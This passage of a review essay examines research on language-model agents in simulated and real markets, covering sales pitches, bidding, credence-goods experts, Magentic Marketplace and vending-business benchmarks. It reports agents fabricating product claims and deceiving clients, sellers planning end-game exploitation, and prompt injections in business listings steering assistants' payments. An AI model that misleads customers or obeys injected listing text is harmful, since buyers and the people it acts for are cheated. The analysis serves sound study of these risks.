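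One trained pitch described a watch case as made of soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. False claims like this might win a sale, but they do not seem to explain Qwen's gains, because its misrepresentation rose more where its sales rose less. With the biographical customers, Qwen gained almost nothing, yet its misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent with rejection fine-tuning. With the demographic customers, it gained up to 7.8 points, and its misrepresentation rose by less than 10 per cent.

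Fine-tuning a model on its own writing could make it less accurate regardless of who chose the texts. A control model trained on randomly picked pitches would help test this, but El and Zou do not report one.

The results outside sales are also mixed. Qwen's social-media posts became more popular with text feedback, gaining 7.5 points, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. Llama's posts also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78 per cent to 6.64 with rejection fine-tuning and 5.53 with text feedback. Across all tasks, models and methods, harm fell in 2 of 20 comparisons using the biographical customers and 7 of 20 using the demographic ones, so the description of the audience influenced whether training appeared harmful.

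GPT-4o's errors add to the uncertainty. Human reviewers agreed with it on 18 of 20 sales pitches, but 20 pitches are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. That rate alone would produce almost half of Llama's original 2.28 per cent.

### A test with real people

El and Zou also showed people pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. In each pair, one pitch came from Llama after training with text feedback and the other from the untrained model. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation.

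This is good evidence that the simulated customers' taste resembled that of real people. It also makes it less likely that the model merely learned a style that language models prefer, a possibility El and Zou raise. The result is less certain than their significance test suggests, because the test treats the 925 choices as independent, although only 38 people made them.

But the participants did not buy anything, so nobody received a watch case and found that it was not silicone. The test therefore supports the simulation's assumptions about which pitches people like, but not those about what happens after a sale.

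### Customers without recourse

The simulated customers cannot check a claim, decline to buy, return a product, leave a review or sue. Training therefore rewards a pitch that wins by a false claim as much as one that wins honestly.

Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a false claim raises a seller's chance of making a sale from 50 to 56 per cent, and a buyer who returns the product costs the seller its profit on that sale. If a share *d* of misled buyers return it, the false claim pays only while

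$$0.56\,(1-d) > 0.50$$

This holds if *d* is below about 11 per cent. If the seller also pays postage or gets a bad review for each return, even fewer returns would make lying unprofitable. In El and Zou's simulation *d* is zero, so any false claim that attracts customers is profitable.

El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, which might reduce the harm. They also argue that their simulation will become more realistic as people let AI agents shop for them, because the real buyer will then be a language model too. That may be true of how the buyer reads a pitch, but the person the agent shops for still receives the product and can complain or return it.

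### Adding ratings and warrants

*TruthMarketTwin*, the simulated shop in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, gives buyers some of this recourse. GPT-4o plays both the buyers and the sellers. A seller chooses whether to supply high or low quality and which to advertise, while the platform fixes the prices. Buyers discover the true quality after purchase and rate the seller, and the rating becomes public after a delay.

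A seller earns $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by selling a low-quality product as high quality. In one version of the market, sellers can also attach a warrant to a product, which requires an $8 deposit for a high-quality claim. If a buyer successfully challenges a false claim, the buyer receives the deposit minus a $1 fee and the seller loses $2 overall. If buyers challenge a share *c* of false claims, a warranted lie earns 6 − 8*c* on average, which is more than an honest sale earns only if *c* is below one quarter. Sellers can avoid this risk by lying without a warrant, so warrants discourage lying only if buyers also prefer warranted products.

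| Average of five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sales of misrepresented products | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' surplus | 776 | 1,485 |

Warrants reduced the share of misrepresented sales from about 13 to 3 per cent, and buyers and sellers both did better. Ratings deter lying less near the end of the simulation, when a seller has few future sales left to lose. When the researchers asked sellers in the ratings-only market about their plans, every seller planned to exploit this. A warrant costs a dishonest seller as much in the last round as in the first. Both versions of the market had ratings, so the comparison does not show how much lying the ratings prevented.

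Some sellers also received messages about higher fees, debts or a price war, meant to put them under financial pressure. With ratings only, these sellers made 7.4 to 9.8 misrepresented sales on average, far fewer than the 45.8 in the market without pressure. This doesn't fit the idea that pressure alone causes deception, but sellers in the pressured markets could also exchange messages, which may explain the difference.

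With warrants, misrepresented sales fell to zero under higher fees and to 1.0 under debt, but under the price war they fell only from 9.8 to 8.0. The paper attributes this to shrinking profit margins, but the platform fixed the prices, so the price war presumably existed only in the messages. GPT-4o may have been responding to the description of a price war rather than to a change in how much it could earn by lying.

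### Penalties that sellers did not act on

A real platform may be unable to verify a seller's claim even after the sale. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a platform whose only evidence is buyers' complaints. Some misled buyers never complain, and some satisfied ones complain by mistake. The sellers are language models. Each is given some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, then writes its own listing. An attribute the seller adds counts as fabricated if the full catalogue record does not support it.

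Their study gives fairly direct evidence that competition increases fabrication. Sellers with distinctive products fabricated very little, but fabrication rose sharply when many sellers offered the same product. Under competitive pressure, fabrication rates were 63 to 80 per cent even with an instruction to be honest. Other instructions may have contributed to these rates. In one prompt, the seller's only objective was to beat competitors on attractiveness, and another included an instruction to ignore generic disclaimers.

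Fabrication also worked on language-model buyers, who chose a listing that included invented features over an honest one at least 80 per cent of the time.

To discourage this, the platform lowers a seller's reputation after complaints by

$$P = c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\;D-\tau)$$

Here *D* is the complaint rate and $\tau$ is the rate the platform forgives, since honest sellers receive some complaints by mistake. The seller's current reputation is *r*, between 0 and 1, and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. The factor $1+\lambda r$ makes the penalty larger for trusted sellers, because Yang and colleagues assume that people question those sellers' claims less. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, but only 89 per cent when the platform forgave no complaints.

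The penalty protected buyers by reducing the sales of sellers who fabricated, but on its own it hardly changed what sellers wrote. When Yang and colleagues sent the same neutral note about workflow, at the same times, to sellers with and without the penalty, both groups fabricated about equally often.

Fabrication fell only when a different note followed a drop in reputation. This note said that the seller's last change was hurting its sales and that it should "reverse that specific change this round". When a version of the note stayed in the seller's instructions, the fabricated share of added claims was 57 and 62 percentage points lower for two open models, and 17 and 34 points lower for two closed ones, than when sellers got the neutral note and no penalty.

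Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, because the sellers stopped fabricating when it lost them sales. But the note described the problem and how to fix it. No group received the note without the penalty, so the sellers might simply have been following instructions.

These sellers adapted only through the text in their prompts, not through retraining. Training models with El and Zou's method could make recourse more effective. If the program discarded every pitch that led to a return, training would favour honest pitches even if the model never inferred why they did better.

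### Bidders who rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents adapt by rewriting their own instructions. Two language models bid for a contract, and GPT-4o, playing the client, picks a winner based on what they write. In one of the 50 scenarios, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants. GPT-4o is nevertheless instructed to consider whether each bidder promised to meet the requirements, and the simulation ends before anyone has to deliver the website.

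The six models' instructions did not mention deception, but the models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions. Each model then reviewed its results and rewrote its strategy once. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64 to 78 per cent. Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 8 to 44 per cent, and its share of deceptive turns rose from 52 to 68 per cent.

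Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rival strategies cannot displace. One rewrite is too short a test of that. The win rates are also hard to interpret because, before rewriting, the two bidders' rates add up to at most 12 per cent for any model, although the client is instructed to name a winner.

In another version, the researchers told bidders not to lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation, although nobody in the simulation could punish them. Gemini-2.5-Pro won every contract under these instructions. But about 40 per cent of turns still contained deception, and Gemini made more distinct false claims per session than bidders usually made without the advice. This version is therefore weak evidence of how a truthful bidder would do, especially since its basic instructions still allowed deception. Ying and colleagues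 acknowledge that their simulation may not capture the long-term effects of reputation.

### The same competition under two payment rules

In Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, agents could not plan to deceive anyone because they did not know the payment rule and received no feedback. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different instructions answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds, and each received 100 units of currency per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one whose instructions were an altered copy of a profitable agent's.

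In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and average accuracy across ten runs rose from 37 to 94 per cent over the 25 rounds. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token, or piece of text, they wrote. Agents that wrote out their working usually got more answers right but went bankrupt sooner, so instructions such as "Silence is mandatory" spread and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent.

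Initial losses were almost the same in the two markets. In the first, an agent with average accuracy lost about 215 units per round (100 − 0.63 × 500 = −215). In the second, an average answer of 309 tokens led to a loss of 209. Both markets removed unprofitable agents and copied profitable ones, but quality rose in one and fell in the other.

Pilgrim and colleagues also replaced agents at random, with no payments. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the rewriting itself may favour careful instructions. Some of the improvement in the first market could therefore have come from rewriting, while the decline in the second happened despite any such effect. The two markets differed in both the fine and the charge for text, and Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market that had both.

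### How much of the deception comes from competition

Competition seems to contribute, since the sellers in Yang and colleagues' study fabricated much more when they offered the same products as their rivals. But it does not always lower quality: Pilgrim and colleagues obtained better answers from competing agents when mistakes were expensive, and warrants reduced misrepresentation among sellers who still competed for the same buyers. Competition probably favours false claims mainly when they attract buyers and cost the seller little.

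Recourse also has to affect how sellers behave. A penalty can redirect sales to honest sellers straight away, but a dishonest seller may continue as before if it does not connect the lost sales with its own claims.

El and Zou's experiments don't show how much of the models' deception comes from competition and how much from customers' lack of recourse, because every trained model competed for customers and no customer had recourse. El and Zou could separate these effects by training one more model on randomly chosen pitches and another on customers who can return misdescribed products. If training on random pitches raised misrepresentation as much as training on winning ones did, fine-tuning would be a better explanation than competition. If allowing returns removed the increase, the lack of recourse would explain most of it.

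## Magentic Marketplace: who gets found, who answers first and who knows more

El and Zou's simulated customers read both pitches before choosing. In a larger market, a buyer considers only the sellers its search returns, and may pay one of them before the others have replied. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source simulation that Microsoft built to study these earlier steps. Assistant agents shop for consumers, service agents sell for businesses, and language models run both. When the paper appeared in October 2025, real agents mostly worked on one side of a market, for example by browsing websites made for people, so hardly any records existed of markets with agents on both sides.

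### One order from search to payment

One simulated customer wants a plate of crispy flautas for about $11, at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her order goes through four steps:

1. Her assistant writes a search query, and the platform returns the names and descriptions of some businesses.
2. The assistant picks businesses to message and asks about their menus, prices and amenities.
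3. Service agents answer, and can send an order proposal that lists items, quantities and prices.
4. The assistant accepts a proposal by paying for it.

Service agents cannot search for customers, so a business that no search returns sells nothing.

Bansal and colleagues generated all the data. They started with a list of menu items, each with an average price and a spread, and gave every customer one to three items and one or two required amenities. They then created each business to sell what one particular customer wants, along with other items, at randomly drawn prices, but only some businesses have the amenities that customer requires. A language model wrote the customers' requests and the businesses' descriptions. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A second dataset replaces restaurants with building contractors.

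The score for customer *i* and purchase *j* is

$$U_{ij} = V_i F_{ij} - P_j$$

*P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase includes every requested item and amenity and 0 otherwise. *V*, the value of a satisfied request, is twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, buying them at that price from a restaurant with every requested amenity scores 22 − 11 = 11, and buying them from one without the requested live music scores −11.

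Consumer welfare is the sum of these scores. It excludes what businesses earn, so a price cut always raises it, even one that would put the restaurant out of business.

### More search results, worse purchases

Bansal and colleagues tested the commercial models GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. They also tested three smaller open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the others from 2025, so even the newest were about a year old by October 2026. No one seems to have published a rerun with 2026 models.

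In the easier condition, called perfect search, the assistant received the three businesses that best matched its request. GPT-4.1 and Gemini nearly reached the highest possible welfare. They did better than a random choice among businesses that met the whole request, so they also found good prices. In the more realistic condition, the assistant wrote its own queries and browsed results ten at a time. Welfare fell, but the commercial models still did better than a shopper who bought from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and never asked about amenities.

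Bansal and colleagues then varied the number of search results. Microsoft's blog post *Magentic Marketplace* gives approximate welfare for the restaurant market, where the best possible total was about 2,200.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
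| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

The post's text gives GPT-5's final score as 1,400, but the description of its chart gives about 1,100, which fits the 44 per cent fall in the paper. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the result may understate its ability.

Bansal and colleagues call this a paradox of choice. The way they made the data probably contributed to it. They built three businesses for each customer, so most of the other 97 results must have been poor matches, and a longer list added many chances to choose badly but few better deals. GPT-5 was already close to the best possible total with three results. In a real city, the fortieth restaurant might serve the same dish for less, so the assistant could benefit from reading that far.

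The models also failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted. Gemini sent more than 100 messages per customer when it had 100 results, and its purchases still got worse. Bansal and colleagues suggest that contacting poorly matched businesses fills the assistant's input with irrelevant text and makes the first proposals to arrive more likely to be bad.

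### The first proposal usually wins

The assistants usually accepted the first proposal. In Microsoft's published results, GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B always did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first of three proposals 93 per cent of the time, Gemini 87 per cent and gpt-oss-20b 80 per cent. The paper's abstract describes a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality.

The range is less exact than it sounds. The lowest rate was GPT-4.1's with contractors, where it chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a 4.5-fold advantage. All these percentages are consistent with 15 choices per condition. With only 15 choices, the ratio cannot exceed 14 to 1 unless one proposal is never chosen.

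The test also probably did not measure speed against quality. Bansal and colleagues do not say that the later proposals were better or cheaper. Their companion test of list position used three identical businesses, and if the proposals in the speed test were also identical, an assistant lost nothing by taking the first. Paying before comparing was still a mistake in general, because the assistants had instructions to find the lowest price. A test of whether speed beats quality would need to include a late proposal that is clearly better, and measure how much better it has to be before the assistant waits for it.

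Order still affects what newer models choose. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) gave models pairs of software tools with identical listings, and being listed first raised a tool's share of choices by about 72 points. In a more exploratory part of the study, Claude favoured the second tool instead. The models saw both options at once, so the study measured the effect of list position rather than arrival time. In Microsoft's simulation, GPT-4.1, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown almost no preference based on list position. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of what booking agents prefer, requires a model to resist the first-proposal effect before its other preferences can be measured.

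### Fake awards and hidden instructions

Bansal and colleagues also gave some businesses dishonest descriptions. These contained fake awards, invented customer reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, or prompt injections, which are passages written to look like instructions to the model. One injection contained an order for assistants to always select a restaurant called Poblano Palate.

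Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored nearly all of these manipulation attempts. Gemini resisted everything except the stronger prompt injection, which contained false claims about a health emergency and an FBI investigation. Injections often led GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B to send every payment to the dishonest business, and fake awards and reviews also worked on the two open models. As in El and Zou's simulation, customers had no recourse, so a restaurant faced no penalty for making up a Michelin listing.

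Praise also works on some 2026 models. In *Advertising to Agents*, adding heavy praise to a listing raised its share by about 43 points for GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, at least as much as adding a verifiable specification did. A warning in the instructions changed the behaviour of only one of five models. Nano and mini are small, so their results may be weak evidence about the strongest models of that year.

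The dishonest businesses used fixed texts written by researchers, whereas real sellers would keep improving theirs. In September 2026, *Toolflation* simulated markets for software tools in which seller agents could rewrite their own listings. Grok 4.6 changed its description in every turn, Claude Opus 5 in 98 per cent of turns, GPT-5.6 Sol in 82 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 77 per cent. A model that resists six fixed descriptions might not resist one that a rival agent has revised many times.

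### What Microsoft varied and what it fixed

Several features of the design give one participant power over another, and Bansal and colleagues varied only some of them.

| Source of power | What they varied | What they fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The platform decides which businesses an assistant sees | Search quality, number of results, position in the list | No business can pay for a better place |
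| Early replies win sales | Order of the proposals | No business can spend money to answer faster |
| One side may have a better model | The model under test | No reported market gives buyers and sellers different models |
| Businesses depend on sales | Nothing | No business can go bankrupt or learn from past sales |

The effects in the first two rows could combine in a real market. With gpt-oss-20b as the assistant, a business whose reply moved from third to first would raise its share of sales twelvefold, from 6.7 to 80 per cent. It could then give up eleven twelfths of its profit on each sale and be no worse off. A platform that controlled the order of replies could charge nearly that much for first place, and businesses would probably try to recover the money by raising prices.

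Bankruptcy would also change the result over time. If slow restaurants closed, the survivors would face less competition and could raise their prices. Microsoft's score measures how well customers did before any such closures or price rises. Bansal and colleagues say they studied static markets and that a natural extension would let both sides learn from repeated dealings.

### Sellers who know what the buyer needs

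A Magentic assistant can find out about live music by asking, but some buyers cannot tell what they need even after paying. A car owner who pays for a new gearbox, for example, may never learn that an oil change would have been enough. Economists call such services credence goods.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to simulate a market for expert services. It copies a laboratory experiment that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter ran with people and published in 2011. Four consumers each have a big or a small problem, with equal chance. They don't know which, but the four experts do. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the consumer, and a consumer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

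Each expert posts one price for each treatment, and consumers see the prices before choosing an expert. An expert can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem (under-treatment), giving the expensive one for a small problem (over-treatment), or charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one (overcharging). In some versions, consumers can verify which treatment they received, which rules out overcharging.

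With verification, a careful consumer can tell from the prices whether to expect honesty. An expert who charges 5 and 9 makes a profit of 3 on either treatment, so has no reason to give the wrong one. A consumer who visits this expert can expect to gain 10 − 7 = 3. An expert who charges 4 and 7 earns 2 on the cheap treatment and only 1 on the expensive one, so makes the most by always giving the cheap one. This solves the consumer's problem half the time, for an expected gain of 5 − 4 = 1, less than the 1.6 from staying away.

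GPT-5.1's average prices were close to these two examples. In single-round markets, experts told to maximise their own payoff charged 5 and 9 and attracted no consumers, while experts with no stated objective charged 4 and 7 and attracted all of them. The simulated consumers seem to have judged how high the prices were rather than the incentives they gave the expert. When the rules required experts to solve every problem, all consumers took part.

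Erlei and Meub also ran markets for 16 rounds. The table compares their results with the human results for the version without verification, where consumers could not recognise an expert from an earlier round. The last four columns differ in only one part of the experts' instructions.

| Average result | Humans | No stated objective | Own payoff | Fairness | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
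| Consumers who visited an expert | 73% | 77% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Customers per active expert | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Price paid | 5.35 | 4.66 | 3.95 | 4.37 | 3.43 |
| Under-treatment of big problems | 73% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 6% |
| Expert's profit per round | 2.36 | 2.04 | 1.31 | −0.01 | −0.82 |
| Consumer's profit per round | 1.21 | 1.61 | 2.50 | 5.55 | 6.23 |

The human experts cheated often but not always, while GPT-5.1 cheated nearly always or hardly ever, depending on its instructions. The designer who writes the instructions therefore largely decides how honest the market is, just as Zheng and colleagues' score largely determined the tax. The experts who cared about the joint payoff lost money in an average round, which was possible only because nobody in the simulation goes out of business.

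Customers were much more concentrated in the simulated markets. This may be because all four consumers were copies of one model reading the same prices, so they were more likely than four people to pick the same expert.

Protections that helped people did little for the simulated consumers. When human consumers could verify their treatment, under-treatment fell from 73 to 53 per cent, and when they could also recognise experts from earlier rounds, it fell to 36 per cent. Among simulated experts who had no stated objective or maximised their own payoff, under-treatment stayed at 97 per cent or above in both cases. A platform that copied these protections from human markets might therefore benefit much less from them, at least with GPT-5.1, the only model in the study.

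Erlei and Meub also conclude that the simulated markets were generally more efficient than the human ones, but this comparison is weaker. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that a market achieves. A human consumer and expert together earned 3.57 per round, and a simulated pair with no stated objective earned 3.65. The published efficiencies are nevertheless 0.13 and 0.47. Human experts, like consumers, had an outside option worth 1.6, while simulated experts without customers got nothing, so the two calculations start from different points:

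$$\frac{3.57-3.2}{6-3.2}=0.13 \qquad\qquad \frac{3.65-1.6}{6-1.6}=0.47$$

Putting the human result on the simulated scale, without the payments to idle experts, gives about 0.25.

The simulated incomes are also hard to reconcile with the cheating. If experts give everybody the cheap treatment, the eight participants together can earn at most about 12 per round on average, whatever the prices. Experts who maximised their own payoff gave almost everybody the cheap treatment, yet participants in their markets together earned about 15 per round when consumers could not recognise the experts and 9.75 when they could. A different mix of big and small problems in the two sets of runs would explain the gap. If so, some of the income effects that Erlei and Meub attribute to reputation may have come from that difference in problems.

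### When one side has the better model

A seller's agent can have an advantage because it knows more or because it runs on a stronger model. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect of a stronger model using people's own belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy. Each got an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents posted offers and haggled on Slack, an office messaging service, without consulting the employees.

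Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, as their agent instead. People exchanged goods only after one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The mixed runs also involved real belongings and real asking prices, but nobody carried out the deals.

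In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Among items that sold in more than one run, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. An Opus seller facing a Haiku buyer would thus get about $5 more than a Haiku seller facing an Opus buyer, a quarter of the average price of $20.05. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Anthropic notes that because agents chose their own deals, the estimates could be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

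Instructions about bargaining style made less difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive haggling got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set. Once Anthropic accounted for those, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

Anthropic also reports that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale with Haiku and 4.05 with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. That split is compatible with no preference, but it is also close to what one would expect if two thirds of people preferred Opus. Participants never received the goods from those runs, so they were judging the deals only on paper.

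The real exchange revealed a problem that Microsoft's score could not detect. One employee's agent, working from a ten-minute interview that left out a great deal, bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. In Magentic, a customer's request contains everything that counts towards its welfare, so an assistant that fulfils the request has succeeded by definition.

Studies with invented goods agree that the model matters, but differ on whether the buyer's or the seller's model matters more. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models got better prices both as buyers and as sellers, and OpenAI's o3 did best overall. The seller's model affected the price much more than the buyer's did. In Project Deal, the two effects were almost equal.

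An agent may fail to use a stronger bargaining position and so gain nothing from it. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models negotiated a sale in which both sides could accept any price from $225,000 to $235,000. Some were told whether the seller's position was strong or weak. In three of four sets of results, the median price was the same whether the seller was strong or weak, and in the fourth it was higher when the seller was weak.

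Agents can also bargain for too long. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared language models with a calculated rational benchmark in supply-chain deals where each side had private information. When the seller made the first offer, the models reached agreement 99.4 per cent of the time and achieved 96.1 per cent of the possible gains. But they took three rounds on average, against 1.5 for the benchmark. After the cost of delay, they kept 65.8 per cent of the gains, while the benchmark kept 92.9 per cent. Microsoft's assistants erred the other way and paid before comparing offers. Magentic Marketplace does not penalise delay, and whether an agent seems hasty or slow may depend on the market used to test it.

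## A vending business in simulation and in a real shop

Unlike a Magentic customer, whose bad purchase affects only one meal, an agent that runs a business has to deal with its mistakes for months. Money spent on the wrong stock in January isn't available in March. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, built a simulated vending machine in February 2025 to test how language models handle this. Later that year, it worked with Anthropic to put a Claude model in charge of a real shop.

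### Five hundred dollars and a demand formula

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives the agent $500 and charges it $2 a day to operate a machine with 12 slots. The agent searches the web for wholesalers, orders goods by email, and instructs a helper program that stocks the machine, sets prices and collects cash. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. The agent sees only the most recent part of its history, but it can keep notes.

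The wholesalers are real companies, but GPT-4o writes their replies, based on what a search engine finds about each company. The customers in this first version do not write or speak at all. They exist only as a daily sales figure for each product. GPT-4o makes up three numbers per product: a reference price *r*, base sales *B*, and an elasticity *e*, which determines how strongly sales respond to price. Backlund and Petersson describe the calculation in words, and in symbols it is roughly

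$$\text{sales} = B\left(1 - e\,\frac{p-r}{r}\right)M$$

Here *p* is the agent's price and *M* adjusts for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of products. The program then adds random noise and limits sales to the stock in the machine.

Suppose a can costs the agent $1, *r* is $2, *B* is 10, *e* is 1.5 and *M* is 1. At $2, the machine sells 10 cans a day for a profit of $10. At $1.50, it sells 13.75 on average, but the profit falls to about $6.90. An agent could learn from these customers that cutting the price by a quarter reduces its profit by almost a third. The customers never ask for a discount, so the agent could not learn to refuse one.

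A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which counts its cash, the money in the machine, and unsold goods at their wholesale price.

### What the first models did

Each model ran the business five times. One person who had not seen the task before ran it once, for five hours.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
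|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Most of the failures began with a misunderstanding about deliveries. Goods could arrive later in the day than the agent expected, so an agent that tried to stock the machine in the morning got an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed, noticed that it was still being charged the $2 fee, and wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. The simulation probably made this worse, because a real landlord would have explained the fee, while the agent received only an automatic reminder to continue the mission.

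The score also did not reflect some bad management. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more than $500 in cash. In the run with the highest net worth, Claude kept ordering new products when it could have restocked from its own storage. Unsold stock was valued at its wholesale price, so the excess did not lower Claude's score.

Backlund and Petersson tested some of their assumptions on GPT-4o mini. With a starting balance of $100, the model sold far fewer items. With a daily fee of $5, every run ended within 100 days. Removing the fee did not increase sales, because the agent often just waited for the next day.

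### A harder version and its latest scores

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year and scores only the final bank balance, so unsold stock is worth nothing. Suppliers may now quote unreasonable prices or deliver something other than what they promised. Deliveries can be late, good suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. Andon Labs based these changes on what it had seen with real vending machines. It also built an Arena, in which several models run competing machines at the same location.

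The table combines the leaderboard with results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). The averages come from five or six runs.

| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
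| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,000 |

The leaderboard gives a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5, so its lead over Opus 4.7 means little. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on a newer vending simulation, points out that a final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. The records of individual runs are more informative. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. Opus 4.8 also often left its machine mostly empty.

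### A fridge in Anthropic's office

The real shop had a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran it in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025 as part of the company's *Project Vend*. The instructions told Claude that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The programmer Simon Willison quotes some of them in *Project Vend*. Claude could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack.

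Claudius lost money. According to Anthropic's follow-up report on *Project Vend* (2025), employees goaded it into selling products at a substantial loss, especially tungsten cubes, heavy blocks of metal. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) adds that they talked it into steep discounts. At one point Claudius also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

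For the second phase, Anthropic moved the shopkeeper to newer Claude models, gave it better tools for checking costs, and added a second agent as chief executive. The shop then lost money less often. In December 2025, Anthropic's testers and *Wall Street Journal* journalists tried the same arrangement with a similar kiosk at the newspaper, but it failed even with a chief executive. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

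### What the simulation could have warned about

Vending-Bench could have shown that an agent might set its prices too low. GPT-4o mini sold more items than the human did but charged so little that its net worth hardly grew. The simulation also gave some warning that the real shop's agent might become confused enough to claim it was wearing a blue blazer. One simulated agent lost track of its situation and reported a crime because it had to pay a $2 fee, and there was no reason to expect such confusion only in simulations.

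The first version could not have shown an agent giving in to a customer, because its customers could not speak. An employee who asks for a discount to see whether it works is not responding to the price, and neither is someone who buys a tungsten cube as a joke. The formula could represent either one only as a change in *B* or *e*, which GPT-4o set before any sales took place. A designer could add language-model customers who plead and joke, but would have to guess how often real ones do. That guess matters for the same reason as the share of buyers who compare prices in the earlier example of a seller with a cost of 4.

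Customers in Vending-Bench 2 can write to the agent, but they mainly do so to complain. Their complaints test almost the opposite of Claudius's weakness, which was giving customers too much, because an agent judged only on its bank balance scores higher when it refuses a refund.

The office shop was not typical either. Anthropic's employees knew that a model was running it, and many of them presumably enjoyed finding its limits. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real machines with more than $14,000 in sales, but according to its *Safety Report August 2025*, they were in the offices of AI companies and companies close to the industry. Customers in a more public place, such as a railway station, might be less inclined to joke with the model and more likely to steal. In 2026, Andon Labs gave a Claude agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco, where it deals with a wider public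 and has two human employees.

The difference between the simulated and real profits doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap, because the models, products, customers and length of time also differed. Backlund and Petersson's published comparison used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the office shop used Sonnet 3.7.

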